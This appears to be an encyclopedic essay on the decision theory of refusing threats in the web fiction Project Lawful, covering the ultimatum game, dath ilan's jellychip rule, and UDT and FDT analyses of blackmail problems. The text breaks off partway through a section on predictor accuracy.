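# Refusing threats and blackmail in the decision theory of Project Lawful

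## The story and the game theory it assumes

*Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, is a very long work of online fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and an author with the pen name lintamande wrote most of it. Its hero comes from dath ilan, an invented world where people grow up learning that a rational agent never gives in to a threat. The rule belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose actions given what it wants and believes. Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the discussion site LessWrong, endorses much the same rule outside fiction.

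### The work and its world

The story is a glowfic, which Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic guide compendium* describes as a cross between a text role-play and a co-written story. Two writers, Alicorn and Kappa, began the genre on the blogging site Dreamwidth, and it now has its own website. Authors take turns posting in a thread, each writing for particular characters. A commenter in *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that the character's picture, name and tag line appear next to each post, with the author's username below them. Occasionally a post has no text, and the expression in the picture is the whole reply.

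Yudkowsky, who posts as "Iarwain", presented the story to LessWrong's readers in *ProjectLawful.com* (2022), when it had passed one million words and was still growing. The finished work runs to about 1.8 million words. Other writers made smaller contributions, and one thread had five authors. *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, which calls for reworking the material into essays, estimated before the story was complete that reading it would take well over 100 hours. It also objected that most of the lessons in rationality are in a small share of the words. Readers have to piece together dath ilan's exact rule from lectures, conversations and private thoughts, and the characters who state it can be mistaken.

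Keltham, the hero, is a young man more selfish than most dath ilani. He dies in a plane crash and wakes up in another world. According to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful* page, he wants to get rich, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children, and so prove to his civilization that it undervalues selfishness.

Dath ilan is scientifically advanced and has hidden its past from its people, few of whom know why. It pays large rewards to anyone who designs lessons that lower the age at which an average child learns the mathematics of cooperation. Yudkowsky had been writing about dath ilan for years, starting with an April Fools' post.

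Golarion, the world where Keltham lands, comes from the tabletop game Pathfinder, and lintamande had already set other glowfic there. Magic works in Golarion, most people are poor, and the dead go to afterlives. Cheliax, the country he arrives in, serves Hell. Its officials read minds to root out heresy and use torture as routine discipline. They work hard to hide this from Keltham while they draw out everything he knows through a research project, the Project Lawful of the title.

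Carissa Sevar, a Chelish army wizard written by lintamande, becomes Keltham's guide and a central figure in the deception. At the start, she hopes to live an unremarkable life and become a devil after she dies.

The gods of Golarion are far more intelligent than any human but can give mortals very little instruction. Asmodeus, whom Cheliax worships, rules Hell, and his devils honour only the exact words of a contract. Pharasma presides over all of Creation. Gods also make deals with one another. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* attributes one softening of Chelish temple policy to a bargain between Asmodeus and the deity Milani.

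Game theory comes up almost immediately, when Keltham remarks in his first conversation with Carissa that her people lack "explicit math about inexploitable equilibria" and infers that they must lack much else. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change.) By the end, the plot depends on game theory. Keltham has learned what Hell is and is preparing to destroy Creation rather than leave it as it is. In a late thread, *if your writing projects never fail, you're not trying impossible enough projects*, he worries about how Pharasma will perceive "the decision theory of threats versus best-alternatives-to-negotiated agreement". A party's best alternative (BATNA) is what it would do for its own reasons if the two sides reached no agreement.

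### Why threats are a puzzle

Suppose a blackmailer demands 1 unit of money and threatens to inflict a harm of 10 on a target who refuses. Inflicting the harm would cost the blackmailer 2, perhaps in wages for a thug. There are four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Target | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | −1 | +1 |
| The target refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat | −10 | −2 |
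| The target refuses and the blackmailer drops the matter | 0 | 0 |

If the choice is between paying and suffering the harm, paying is obviously better for the target. But once the target has refused, the blackmailer has already failed to get the money, and carrying out the threat only lowers the blackmailer's payoff from 0 to −2. The threat is therefore not credible, since game theorists call a threat credible only if the person making it would want to carry it out after a refusal or would be unable to back down.

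Backward induction is the formal version of that reasoning. You work out what the player will do at the last decision in the game, treat that as settled, and then move back to the decision before it. Here the last decision is the blackmailer's, after the target refuses. Carrying out the threat would give him −2 and dropping it gives him 0, so he drops it. The target can foresee this, and so compares losing 1 by giving in with losing nothing by refusing, and refuses. The blackmailer can foresee the refusal, so he has no reason to make the threat.

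So in theory, blackmail of this kind should never happen. But the argument requires strong assumptions: both sides know the numbers, each knows that the other reasons this way, and they meet only once.

Without the first two assumptions, refusing can be the worse choice. A target who thinks the blackmailer will carry out the threat with probability *p* expects to lose 10*p* by refusing and 1 by paying, so paying is better whenever *p* is above one in ten. The blackmailer only has to convince the target that he might be spiteful or crazy enough to act.

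Without the third assumption, carrying out a threat can become profitable. A blackmailer who threatens several victims in turn might lose 2 by hurting the first and then collect 1 from each of the next three, who have heard what he did, leaving him 1 ahead.

Suppose a blackmailer carries out his threat whenever a target refuses to pay. If a fraction *q* of his targets pay, he makes *q* − 2(1 − *q*) per threat, which is positive only when *q* is above two thirds. If fewer pay, he loses money and has reason to stop. Whether this sort of blackmail exists therefore depends on how targets in general respond. But a target who has already been threatened seems to himself to be choosing only between −1 for paying and −10 for refusing. Much of the argument about dath ilan's rule is about whether he should see his choice that way.

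### Commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how a threat becomes credible. In his view, a threat is distinctive because the threatener says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes. He therefore needs a commitment, a way to bind himself in advance to carrying out the threat. Schelling concluded that a bargainer can gain by giving up options.

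His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away, and he can prove it. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price. A negotiator can also commit himself by staking his reputation in public, or by sending an agent who has no power to change the instructions.

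The same trick works for the blackmailer. Suppose he signs a contract under which he forfeits 3 if he ever fails to carry out a threat. After a refusal, he now loses 3 by dropping the matter and only 2 by carrying out the threat, so he will carry it out. Backward induction now gives the opposite result. The target foresees the harm, prefers −1 to −10, and pays.

A target could use the same device by signing a contract to forfeit 10 if he ever pays a blackmailer. Paying would then cost him 11, which is worse than the harm, so he would refuse even a threat that he fully believes. A blackmailer who learns of that contract in time has no reason to sign his own. If each signs without knowing about the other's contract, they end up at −10 and −2, the worst row in the table for both. Schelling was clear that a commitment works only if the other side can see it, and the example also shows that the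 outcome can depend heavily on who commits first.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a simple model of bargaining. An experimenter puts up, say, $10, and one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide it. The other player, the responder, accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. They play only once.

Many ordinary deals resemble the ultimatum game. If a used car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, a sale creates $3,000 of value, and any price in between divides that value between them. A buyer who convincingly refuses to go above $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of the $3,000, in effect $1 out of $10.

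By backward induction, the responder accepts a dollar because it is better than nothing, and the proposer, foreseeing this, offers only a dollar. In one set of laboratory results, however, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. At those rates, a proposer earns an average of $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1. Refusing low offers therefore looks less silly, since it gives even a greedy proposer a reason to be fair. About 85% of proposers in the experiments offered at least $4.

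Responders care about more than the size of the offer. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that people accept $2 far more readily when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. Responders seem to be reacting to the proposer's choice. This may be because rejection serves to encourage better offers, since rejecting a forced $2 could not teach any proposer to offer more. Dath ilani schooling refines this instinct by teaching responders to reject unfair offers just often enough that proposers don't gain by making them.

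### Causal decision theory and the hitchhiker

The blackmailer who backs down, the target who pays once he believes the threat, and the responder who takes the single dollar all reason by causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory in academic work. Each picks the available act with the best causal consequences. Each treats the past as fixed and doesn't count it in an act's favor.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why someone might want a different theory. A selfish traveller is stranded in a desert without his wallet and will die if he stays. The driver who pulls up is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. She will take him to town if he will pay her $10 once they arrive.

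A CDT agent in Parfit's hitchhiker would not pay once he reached town, because he would already have had the ride and paying would only make him $10 poorer. He knows this in the desert, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay. The driver can tell and leaves without him. A traveller who would pay in town gets home for $10.

The driver doesn't need to be infallible. Suppose she judges correctly with probability *r*, whichever kind of traveller she meets, and the traveller values his life at $1 million. A traveller who would pay expects *r* × $999,990, and one who would not pay expects (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000. The one who would pay does better as soon as *r* is a few millionths above one half.

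A traveller who follows CDT can understand all of this. He would gladly sign a binding contract in the desert if he were offered one, because signing would cause the driver to take him, but no contract is available. Schelling described the same problem with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would like to promise silence. Both would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself to keep that promise, but he may have no way to do so.

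*Project Lawful* replies to this in the thread where Keltham prepares to face Pharasma. According to the narration, a coherent agent never needs to bind itself, because where it would gain by predictably doing something, "it can just predictably do that thing". On this view the traveller needs no contract as long as he is someone who pays. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares built a theory along these lines, functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted, including when the driver predicts it. In a related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent follows a policy, which is a rule for every situation it might face. It picks the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in.

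The same reasoning might apply to blackmail, since a sensible blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, just as the driver helps only people she expects to pay. People dispute how far the likeness goes. Defenders of dath ilan's rule hold that an agent who predictably refuses gives threateners no reason to threaten, and so should refuse even when a threat arrives anyway. Critics who favor CDT answer that once the threat is real, accepting a loss of 10 to save 1 is irrational, even if the disposition to refuse was useful earlier. Others object that a threatener can also adopt a fixed policy of threatening and punishing regardless of how the target responds, and that nothing in the theory makes the target's policy come first. Others think refusal works in dath ilan because nearly everyone there refuses and knows that the others do, so a lone refuser elsewhere would just get hurt.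 Some readers doubt that anyone has drawn a usable line between a threat and a hard bargain, since "I will reject anything under $5" is also a promise to harm both sides unless the other gives way. People who expect advanced AI systems to bargain with one another disagree about whether such systems would settle on ignoring threats or race to commit themselves first.

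## What dath ilani are taught about threats and unfair offers

Keltham states the rule most bluntly after learning, to his bafflement, that teachers in Golarion punish their pupils. He argues that if someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight back, even though a broken arm is much worse than losing your shoes. The blackmail victim who could lose 10 by refusing and only 1 by paying faces the same kind of choice.

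Keltham's advice makes sense only if robbers consider how their victims will react. A man who wants shoes and knows that people will fight to keep theirs would do better to buy a pair.

The parable fits robbery better than it fits a classroom. A teacher who hits a child for a wrong answer may be training a habit, as people train animals, and the habit can form without the child weighing any demand. Keltham's argument about bargaining doesn't really address this kind of training, but dath ilan has organised its laws and a good part of its schooling around that argument.

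### Law and government

One dath ilani maxim is that nobody should design Civilization, as they call their society, so that it would "stop working if people started behaving more rationally". A law that people keep only because they fear the punishment works only as long as they give in to threats. Dath ilan goes to great lengths to teach children not to give in, so such a law would become less effective as schools taught this better.

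A punishment needs a purpose besides deterrence. Exiling killers has one, because it makes everyone else safer even if it never deters anyone from killing. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes, as Golarion does, uses up resources and gains the state nothing unless it scares others into paying.

In *Insights from Dath Ilan* (2022), a series of story extracts with commentary, David Udell compares this treatment of criminal law to the slogan that the United States does not negotiate with terrorists. In his view, people who give in to threats have good reason to change how they make decisions, because threateners single them out.

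Theft is a harder case. One example in the story is a dath ilani whose shirt has been stolen and who would have to spend more than the shirt is worth to catch the thief. The victim hunts him anyway, reasoning that the thief will do less damage if the first person he robs goes after him than if the tenth does, or nobody. As an invented example, suppose each shirt is worth 20 and a hunt costs 50. The total loss is 70 if the first victim acts and 250 if everyone waits until the tenth theft.

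The hunt leaves the victim worse off but benefits the group as a whole. It also conflicts a little with the maxim. Stopping this thief may be worth 50 even if no other thief hears about it. But if the hunt is really meant to discourage thieves in general, it looks a lot like the punishments that dath ilani refuse to rely on.

Keltham finds it hard to understand how a coercive ruler could last. *David Udell's Shortform* quotes a passage in which Keltham imagines a dath ilani city whose people wake up with a false memory that the city has had a pharaoh for decades, and that he may order any woman he likes to his chambers. The first woman he summoned would wonder why she was obeying when she would rather not. Somebody else would probably have already asked, first thing in the morning, why the city had a pharaoh. Within an hour the pharaoh would be gone, and the citizens would have deduced that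 someone had tampered with their memories, because their history no longer made sense.

In a later lecture on government, Keltham describes even ownership as something people agree to pretend. A field belongs to someone because everyone else acts as though it had that person's name on it. As a small boy he resisted this because he felt that objects simply had owners. One of the Watchers, the adults who supervise dath ilani children, asked him to imagine that a woman called Elzbeth owned all the land in the world. Keltham replied that this was fair if she had got it through a series of clever trades. The Watcher pointed out that children born afterwards would get nothing in return for respecting her claim, so they might as well stop respecting it. Keltham "growled and stomped around for a while" and gave in.

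Dath ilani judge their government in the same way, by comparing it with their best alternative, which is to overthrow it and start again. They rehearse the overthrow at a festival every year. They estimate that a real one would cost about 5% of a year's output, or around twenty days' income for everyone, and the rehearsals help to keep that cost down. The lower the cost, the less harm a government can do before its citizens would rather overthrow it.

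All this assumes that people can recognise a fair share of the gains from cooperating and know how to respond when someone offers them less.

### Dividing twelve jellychips

Dath ilani children learn about unfair offers by playing the ultimatum game with 12 jellychips, a kind of sweet. After they have struggled with the game for a day, older children tell them the solution.

Suppose the responder thinks that 6 jellychips each is fair, and the proposer asks to keep *x*. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects to get *p* × *x* jellychips. A proposer who asks for 6 gets 6 for certain, so the responder has to keep *p* × *x* below 6 to make asking for more a worse choice. The responder therefore always accepts an offer of 6 or more jellychips, and accepts a lower offer with a probability slightly below 6/*x*.

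The table rounds each probability down to a convenient figure under that ceiling.

| Split (proposer : responder) | Ceiling, 6/*x* | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:6 | 100% | 100% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7:5 | 85.7% | 85% | 5.95 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| 8:4 | 75% | 74% | 5.92 | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| 9:3 | 66.7% | 65% | 5.85 | 1.95 | 4.20 |

The chance of refusal has to rise as the offers get worse. If the responder turned down every unfair offer 15% of the time, a proposer could ask for 11 and expect 9.35. The chance of accepting a demand for *x* also has to be slightly below 6/*x*. At exactly 6/*x*, the proposer would expect 6 whatever he asked for, and would have no reason to prefer the fair split.

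Nearly all the destroyed value comes out of the responder's share. Faced with an 8:4 split, a responder who accepts gets 4, while one who follows the rule gets 2.96 on average. The proposer averages only 0.08 less than he would from a fair split. The rule therefore leaves the responder worse off once an 8:4 offer has been made, but he gains overall because it deters proposers from making such offers.

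Keltham's shoes fit the same formula. A robber's fair share of them is zero, so the ceiling on the chance of handing them over is zero too, however many pairs he wants. (Some readers have extended the arithmetic to threats that cost something to carry out, with less absolute results.)

The older children insist that the table is not a scale of punishments, and a Watcher repeats the point. An unfair offer may be an honest mistake, especially in situations more complicated than this game. Somebody who wanted to punish an 8:4 offer would refuse it every time and leave the proposer with nothing. The dath ilani responder refuses just often enough to make asking for 8 unprofitable, which leaves the proposer with an expected 5.92.

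When the children play again, there is less anger and shouting. Sometimes one of them rolls a die and turns an offer down. The child who made the offer still goes without his jellychips, but he doesn't take it personally, because he knows that everybody is following the same procedure, which they call the Algorithm. People disagree about whether a policy of refusing unfair offers is itself a kind of threat.

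Children who honestly disagree about what is fair can still make most of their deals. If the proposer thinks a 7:5 split is fair and the responder thinks 6:6 is, they agree 85% of the time. Neither gains by exaggerating. A proposer who pushes for 8 lowers his expected payoff from 5.95 to 5.92. A responder who pretends to think the proposer deserves only 5 would have to accept the same 7:5 offer less than 5/7 of the time, and his expected payoff would fall from 4.25 to about 3.6.

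A proposer can also use the rule. If he thinks 6:6 is fair but the responder insists on 7, he can offer 7 with a probability just under 6/7, and otherwise offer less and accept the refusal.

In practice, the children are more generous than the arithmetic requires. A proposer who isn't sure what is fair may add an extra jellychip to be safe, and a responder who thinks he has received too much may give one back. The adults plan to keep them playing until their ideas of fairness converge and refusals become rarer. According to the narration, dath ilan would not play this way with true aliens. That seems wise, because a player who adjusts his idea of fairness after each refusal can lose out to one who never adjusts. If the stubborn player keeps insisting on 8:4, the other may gradually come to see 8:4 as normal and accept the exploitation that the rule was supposed to prevent.

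In the next exercise, a fair split is harder to work out. Two children earn 12 jellychips by solving a puzzle together, but sometimes one of them has to work much harder than the other. Somebody suggests that the children each rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and divide the jellychips in that ratio. This depends on honest ratings, which the narrator thinks is less of a problem for dath ilani children than it would be for adults in Golarion.

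Dath ilan's adults favor a different standard, the Shapley value, which gives each member of a group the average of what he adds over all the orders in which the members could have joined. If neither of two people can produce anything alone, each gets half of the net gain. Suppose two children earn 12 jellychips together, and one's effort is equivalent to 3 jellychips and the other's to 1. The net gain is 12 − 4 = 8, so each should come out 4 ahead, and the right split is 7:5. Dividing in proportion to effort gives 9:3 instead, which leaves the harder worker 6 ahead and the other 2.

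If the harder worker proposes 9:3 in good faith to a partner who judges fairness by the Shapley value, the fair share in the formula is 7 instead of 6. The partner accepts with a probability just under 7/9, so the two agree about three times in four despite having quite different theories of fairness.

### Two simpler rules

A child might reasonably ask why anyone needs dice, since rejecting every offer below half already gives the proposer no reason to ask for more than 6 and is easier to remember.

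Another simple rule is to accept with a probability equal to the fraction offered, so a responder offered 5 of the 12 jellychips accepts 5/12 of the time. A proposer who offers a fraction *f* then expects (1 − *f*) × *f* of the total. This is highest when *f* is one half, so the fair split is also the proposer's best offer under this rule.

The three rules give different results when someone makes an unfair offer anyway. Each cell below shows what the proposer and the responder expect to get.

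| Split | Reject below half | Accept with the fraction offered | Jellychip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| 7:5 | 0 and 0 | 2.92 and 2.08 | 5.95 and 4.25 |
| 8:4 | 0 and 0 | 2.67 and 1.33 | 5.92 and 2.96 |
| 9:3 | 0 and 0 | 2.25 and 0.75 | 5.85 and 1.95 |

Rejecting any offer below half works perfectly when both players agree exactly on what is fair, but if they differ by a single jellychip, they get nothing. If the responder instead accepts with a probability equal to the fraction offered, a low offer still has some chance of success, but the responder also rejects a fair 6:6 offer half the time.

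Doubling the probability of acceptance fixes that second fault. The responder then always accepts half and accepts 5 of the 12 about 83% of the time, so the proposer expects 5.83 from a 7:5 split and 4.50 from a 9:3 split. This deters unfair offers, but more harshly than necessary. The jellychip rule sets the chance of acceptance as close as possible to the highest level that doesn't reward the proposer for asking too much.

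### Yudkowsky's earlier versions

Yudkowsky had the central idea at a workshop of his research institute, years before he wrote the story. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with two programs that can read each other's code and will play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

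Two programs playing four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma score 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. If one program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the other cooperates in all four, accepting would give the first program 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8. If it accepted, anyone who could read its code would offer it this deal and never the fair one, in which both cooperate in every round.

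From this he drew the general principle that an agent should accept less than its fair result only if the other side also gets less than its own fair result. He noted that this rules out giving in to blackmail, since a successful blackmailer gets more than a fair arrangement would give him.

The principle allows compromise with someone who honestly disagrees about what is fair. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, and the other agent thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you agree to 11 and 13, you encourage others to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. If you refuse, you each get 8. But you could settle for 10 and let the other agent have 11. You both get more than 8, but the other agent gets less than the 12 you would have given it, so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness.

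In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI and bargaining, suggested a less wasteful method: each side gets what the other considers its fair share. In the same example, you would get 11 and the other agent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the other agent now gets 12 no matter what it claims for itself, so it could announce that 9 for you and 14 for itself was fair, which would reduce your share to 9 and leave its own at 12.

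One commenter used the name "pirates" for agents who, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for you. Unlike Armstrong's method, Yudkowsky's gives a pirate a reason to treat you fairly, because even a tiny penalty makes unfairness the worse option for the pirate. This is why the children accept with slightly less than 6/7 probability. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, later generalized the idea mathematically, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

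The 2013 compromise requires the two sides to find a deal that is somewhat worse for both. The ultimatum game has no such deals, because the responder can only accept or reject the offer. The responder can create them by accepting only some of the time. If the responder accepts a 7:5 split 85% of the time, the two sides get 5.95 and 4.25 on average.

Probabilities of this kind appear in *Ultimatum Game*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found. The players divide $10. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and is offered a lower amount, *q* dollars, they accept with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. They accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, which gives the proposer an expected gain of about $4.98 and the responder about $3.32. The exponent keeps the proposer's expected gain slightly below the $5 they would get from a fair offer, and the shortfall grows as the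 offer gets worse.

Yudkowsky was responding to Armstrong's proof that every waste-free method of bargaining gives someone a reason to misrepresent what they want. Keeping people honest therefore requires some waste, and the sensible aim is to waste as little as possible.

How far below the ceiling a responder should stay depends on how lenient other responders are. In an example from Arbital, you accept $3 offers 70% of the time, so a proposer expects $4.90 from making one. More lenient people accept them 90% of the time, so he expects $6.30 from them. If he can't tell you apart from the lenient people, and they make up more than 1 in 14 of the population, he does better offering everyone $3 than offering a fair split. You then have to refuse more often to make up for their leniency.

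Perhaps this explains why real people reject low offers so often. Among experimental subjects who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, 51% accepted $3, well below the ceiling of 71%. That is too harsh by dath ilani standards. But 92% accepted $4, which is too lenient by the same standards, because a proposer would earn $5.52 on average by offering these subjects $4 and only $4.95 by offering $5.

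### What the rule takes for granted

The arithmetic can protect any split the responder starts from, but it doesn't determine which split is fair. Suppose a responder sincerely believed that the proposer deserved only 2 of the 12 jellychips. If the proposer tried to keep *x* chips, where *x* is more than 2, the responder could accept with a probability slightly below 2/*x*. The proposer would then do best by keeping 2 and giving away 10.

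Arbital gives an example using logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's umbrella name for functional decision theory, updateless decision theory and their relatives. Arbital's analysis is that an LDT responder who faces a proposer using causal decision theory (CDT) should reject any offer below $9. The proposer predicts this and offers $9. If the roles are reversed, the LDT proposer offers $1 and the CDT responder accepts it.

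Fairness matters only when two LDT agents bargain, because neither has an obvious way to commit first. According to the page, nobody has derived a formal solution for that case. Yudkowsky's proposal is informal, and its main advantage is that once both sides have roughly the same fair point in mind, neither gains by claiming a larger or smaller share. The jellychip rule is therefore a plausible convention for reasoners of the same kind, but not a theorem about how all rational agents must bargain.

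To apply the rule, the responder also has to know what the proposer stands to gain. For example, the used car is worth $5,000 to its seller and $8,000 to its buyer, so dividing the gains equally puts the price at $6,500. If the buyer offers $6,000, he would keep $2,000 of the gains instead of $1,500, so the seller should accept with a probability just under 75%. But if the buyer persuades the seller that the car is worth only $7,000 to him, $6,000 looks fair and the seller accepts at once, so the buyer pays $500 less than the fair price by hiding how much he values the car.

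The buyer's other options also matter. In Yudkowsky's 2013 post, a seller responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. This achieves nothing if the buyer can get the other half next door on the same terms.

Both children in the jellychip example count in the same unit, but two agents' preferences generally have no common scale. You can double every number that represents what one agent wants without changing its choices, so "12 each" has no meaning until somebody decides how to compare the two agents' preferences. Yudkowsky knew this, and in 2013 he assumed a "magical" method for finding the fair outcome.

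The chance of acceptance is less sensitive to the choice of unit because it depends on the ratio of the proposer's fair gain to the gain he asks for, and doubling both doesn't change the ratio. The responder needs a common scale to decide what is fair, but not to decide how often to refuse.

Refusing also makes sense only if someone on the other side could have offered more. Nobody should turn down a field because it yields an unfairly small amount of grain. But Arbital recommends applying the rule to a robot that rejects everything below $9, if you believe somebody designed it that way. You would then offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that nobody gains by building such robots.

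Finally, the proposer has to know and believe the responder's policy before he makes his offer. Dath ilani children know one another's policies because they all had the same lesson. Arbital assumes that the two agents can predict each other by simulation, proof or abstract reasoning. Two strangers bargaining over a car have no shared lesson and can't predict each other in these ways. If the seller secretly plans to roll a die, the plan won't improve the buyer's offer, and the seller will sometimes refuse a sale he would have been glad to make.

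## The case for refusal from functional and updateless decision theory

Keltham advises fighting a robber who demands your shoes. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) will conclude that you should hand them over, because once the robber is in front of you, fighting can't change his decision to come. From 2009 onwards, people connected with LessWrong and with Yudkowsky's institute developed theories under which fighting can be the right choice even then. Blackmail was one of their standard test cases.

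### Two ideas about what an agent chooses

Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless" decision theory but had not published it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had little hope that he would do so soon, and in August 2009 posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, that drew partly on other people's suggestions. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code and has a record, X, of everything it remembers and perceives. The problem is how it should choose its output.

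Dai's post doesn't use the name updateless decision theory (UDT), according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, but that is what people came to call his answer. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation. The agent considers every policy *f*, meaning every way of matching outputs to inputs, and works out

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

Here *E* is one way the world might go, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely it is if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before it looks at X, then does whatever that policy prescribes for X. The theory is called "updateless" because seeing X never changes the probabilities.

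Soares and Fallenstein (2015) show how this applies to blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an AI has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code and can predict it perfectly. He has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI wires him $100 million within a day. He is very risk-averse, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

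After the release, a CDT agent pays because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. An agent that compares policies sees that "pay if the virus appears" costs it $100 million, while "refuse if the virus appears" costs it nothing, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

A CDT agent would agree with this beforehand. If it could rewrite itself before the researcher got the code, it would turn itself into an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein devised a second problem, Retro Blackmail, to show that a CDT agent sometimes wouldn't repair itself this way.

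In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the AI's original code, and the AI then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to use the virus. His prediction takes that chance into account. The AI would do well to make itself refuse, since he could tell from the original code that it would. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does to itself now can affect the copy he is studying. If that copy leads him to expect payment, the virus is coming anyway, and the agent is better off if it can still pay. A CDT agent that was certain the virus was coming would even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse, since being able to pay would save it $50 million.

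An agent that chooses by policy still fails in Retro Blackmail if it counts only the causal effects of its policy. It also needs the idea behind timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010 and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached independently. On this view, a decision is the output of an algorithm, and the same algorithm gives the same output wherever it runs. If the AI decides to repair itself, so does the version of it that the researcher is reasoning about, and he therefore leaves the AI alone.

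Yudkowsky and Soares developed these ideas into FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein made a shorter case for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. To keep the presentation simple, both papers mostly describe agents as choosing acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT.

### How an FDT agent chooses

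FDT depends on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both are computing the same function. Each calculator's behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. A good predictor of your choices is like the second calculator, since she has some way of working out what your decision procedure will produce.

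FDT keeps the causal dependencies that CDT recognises, such as when a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris shows, and adds logical ones. It doesn't count coincidences as dependencies. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink had the Paris one been green.

Both papers also compare FDT with evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. In the table, *x* is what the agent has observed, *a* is a possible act and *V* is the value of the outcome. "Set" means to change one thing directly in a model of the world, and then change only what depends on it.

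| Theory | The agent's question | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Which act would be the best news? | Expected *V*, given *x* and *a* |
| CDT | Which act would cause the best outcome? | Expected *V*, given *x*, after setting the act to *a* |
| FDT | Which output of my decision procedure would give the best outcome? | Expected *V*, after setting the procedure's output on *x* to *a* |

The three theories also use the observation *x* differently. EDT and CDT agents consider only worlds in which they observed *x*. An FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which of its possible decisions it is now making, so it can still consider worlds in which it would never have observed *x*. It needs to consider those worlds to justify refusing a blackmailer whose letter has arrived.

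Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theory to a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she foresees that the target will pay. The target receives a blackmail letter from her.

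An FDT agent would reason as follows:

1. I have received the letter, so I am deciding what my procedure produces when it receives such a letter.
2. Two things depend on that: my reply, and the blackmailer's prediction of my reply.
3. If my procedure produces "pay", she foresees it and starts the program, and I lose $1,000.
4. If it produces "refuse", she foresees that and never starts the program, and I lose nothing.
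5. So I refuse.

EDT and CDT agents both pay, because they take it as given that the program is already running and choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000.

If the predictor is perfect, nobody who would refuse ever receives the letter, so the fourth step is less absurd than it sounds coming from somebody who has received it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent who refuses as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really facing the threat or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. When predictors make mistakes, some people who refuse do get letters and suffer the full harm. Whether refusing is still the better policy depends on how often that happens.

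### How good the prediction has to be

In the earlier blackmail example, the target loses 1 by paying and 10 from the harm. Suppose the blackmailer predicts a target's policy correctly with probability *q*, whichever policy it is. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and he always carries out the threat if they refuse.

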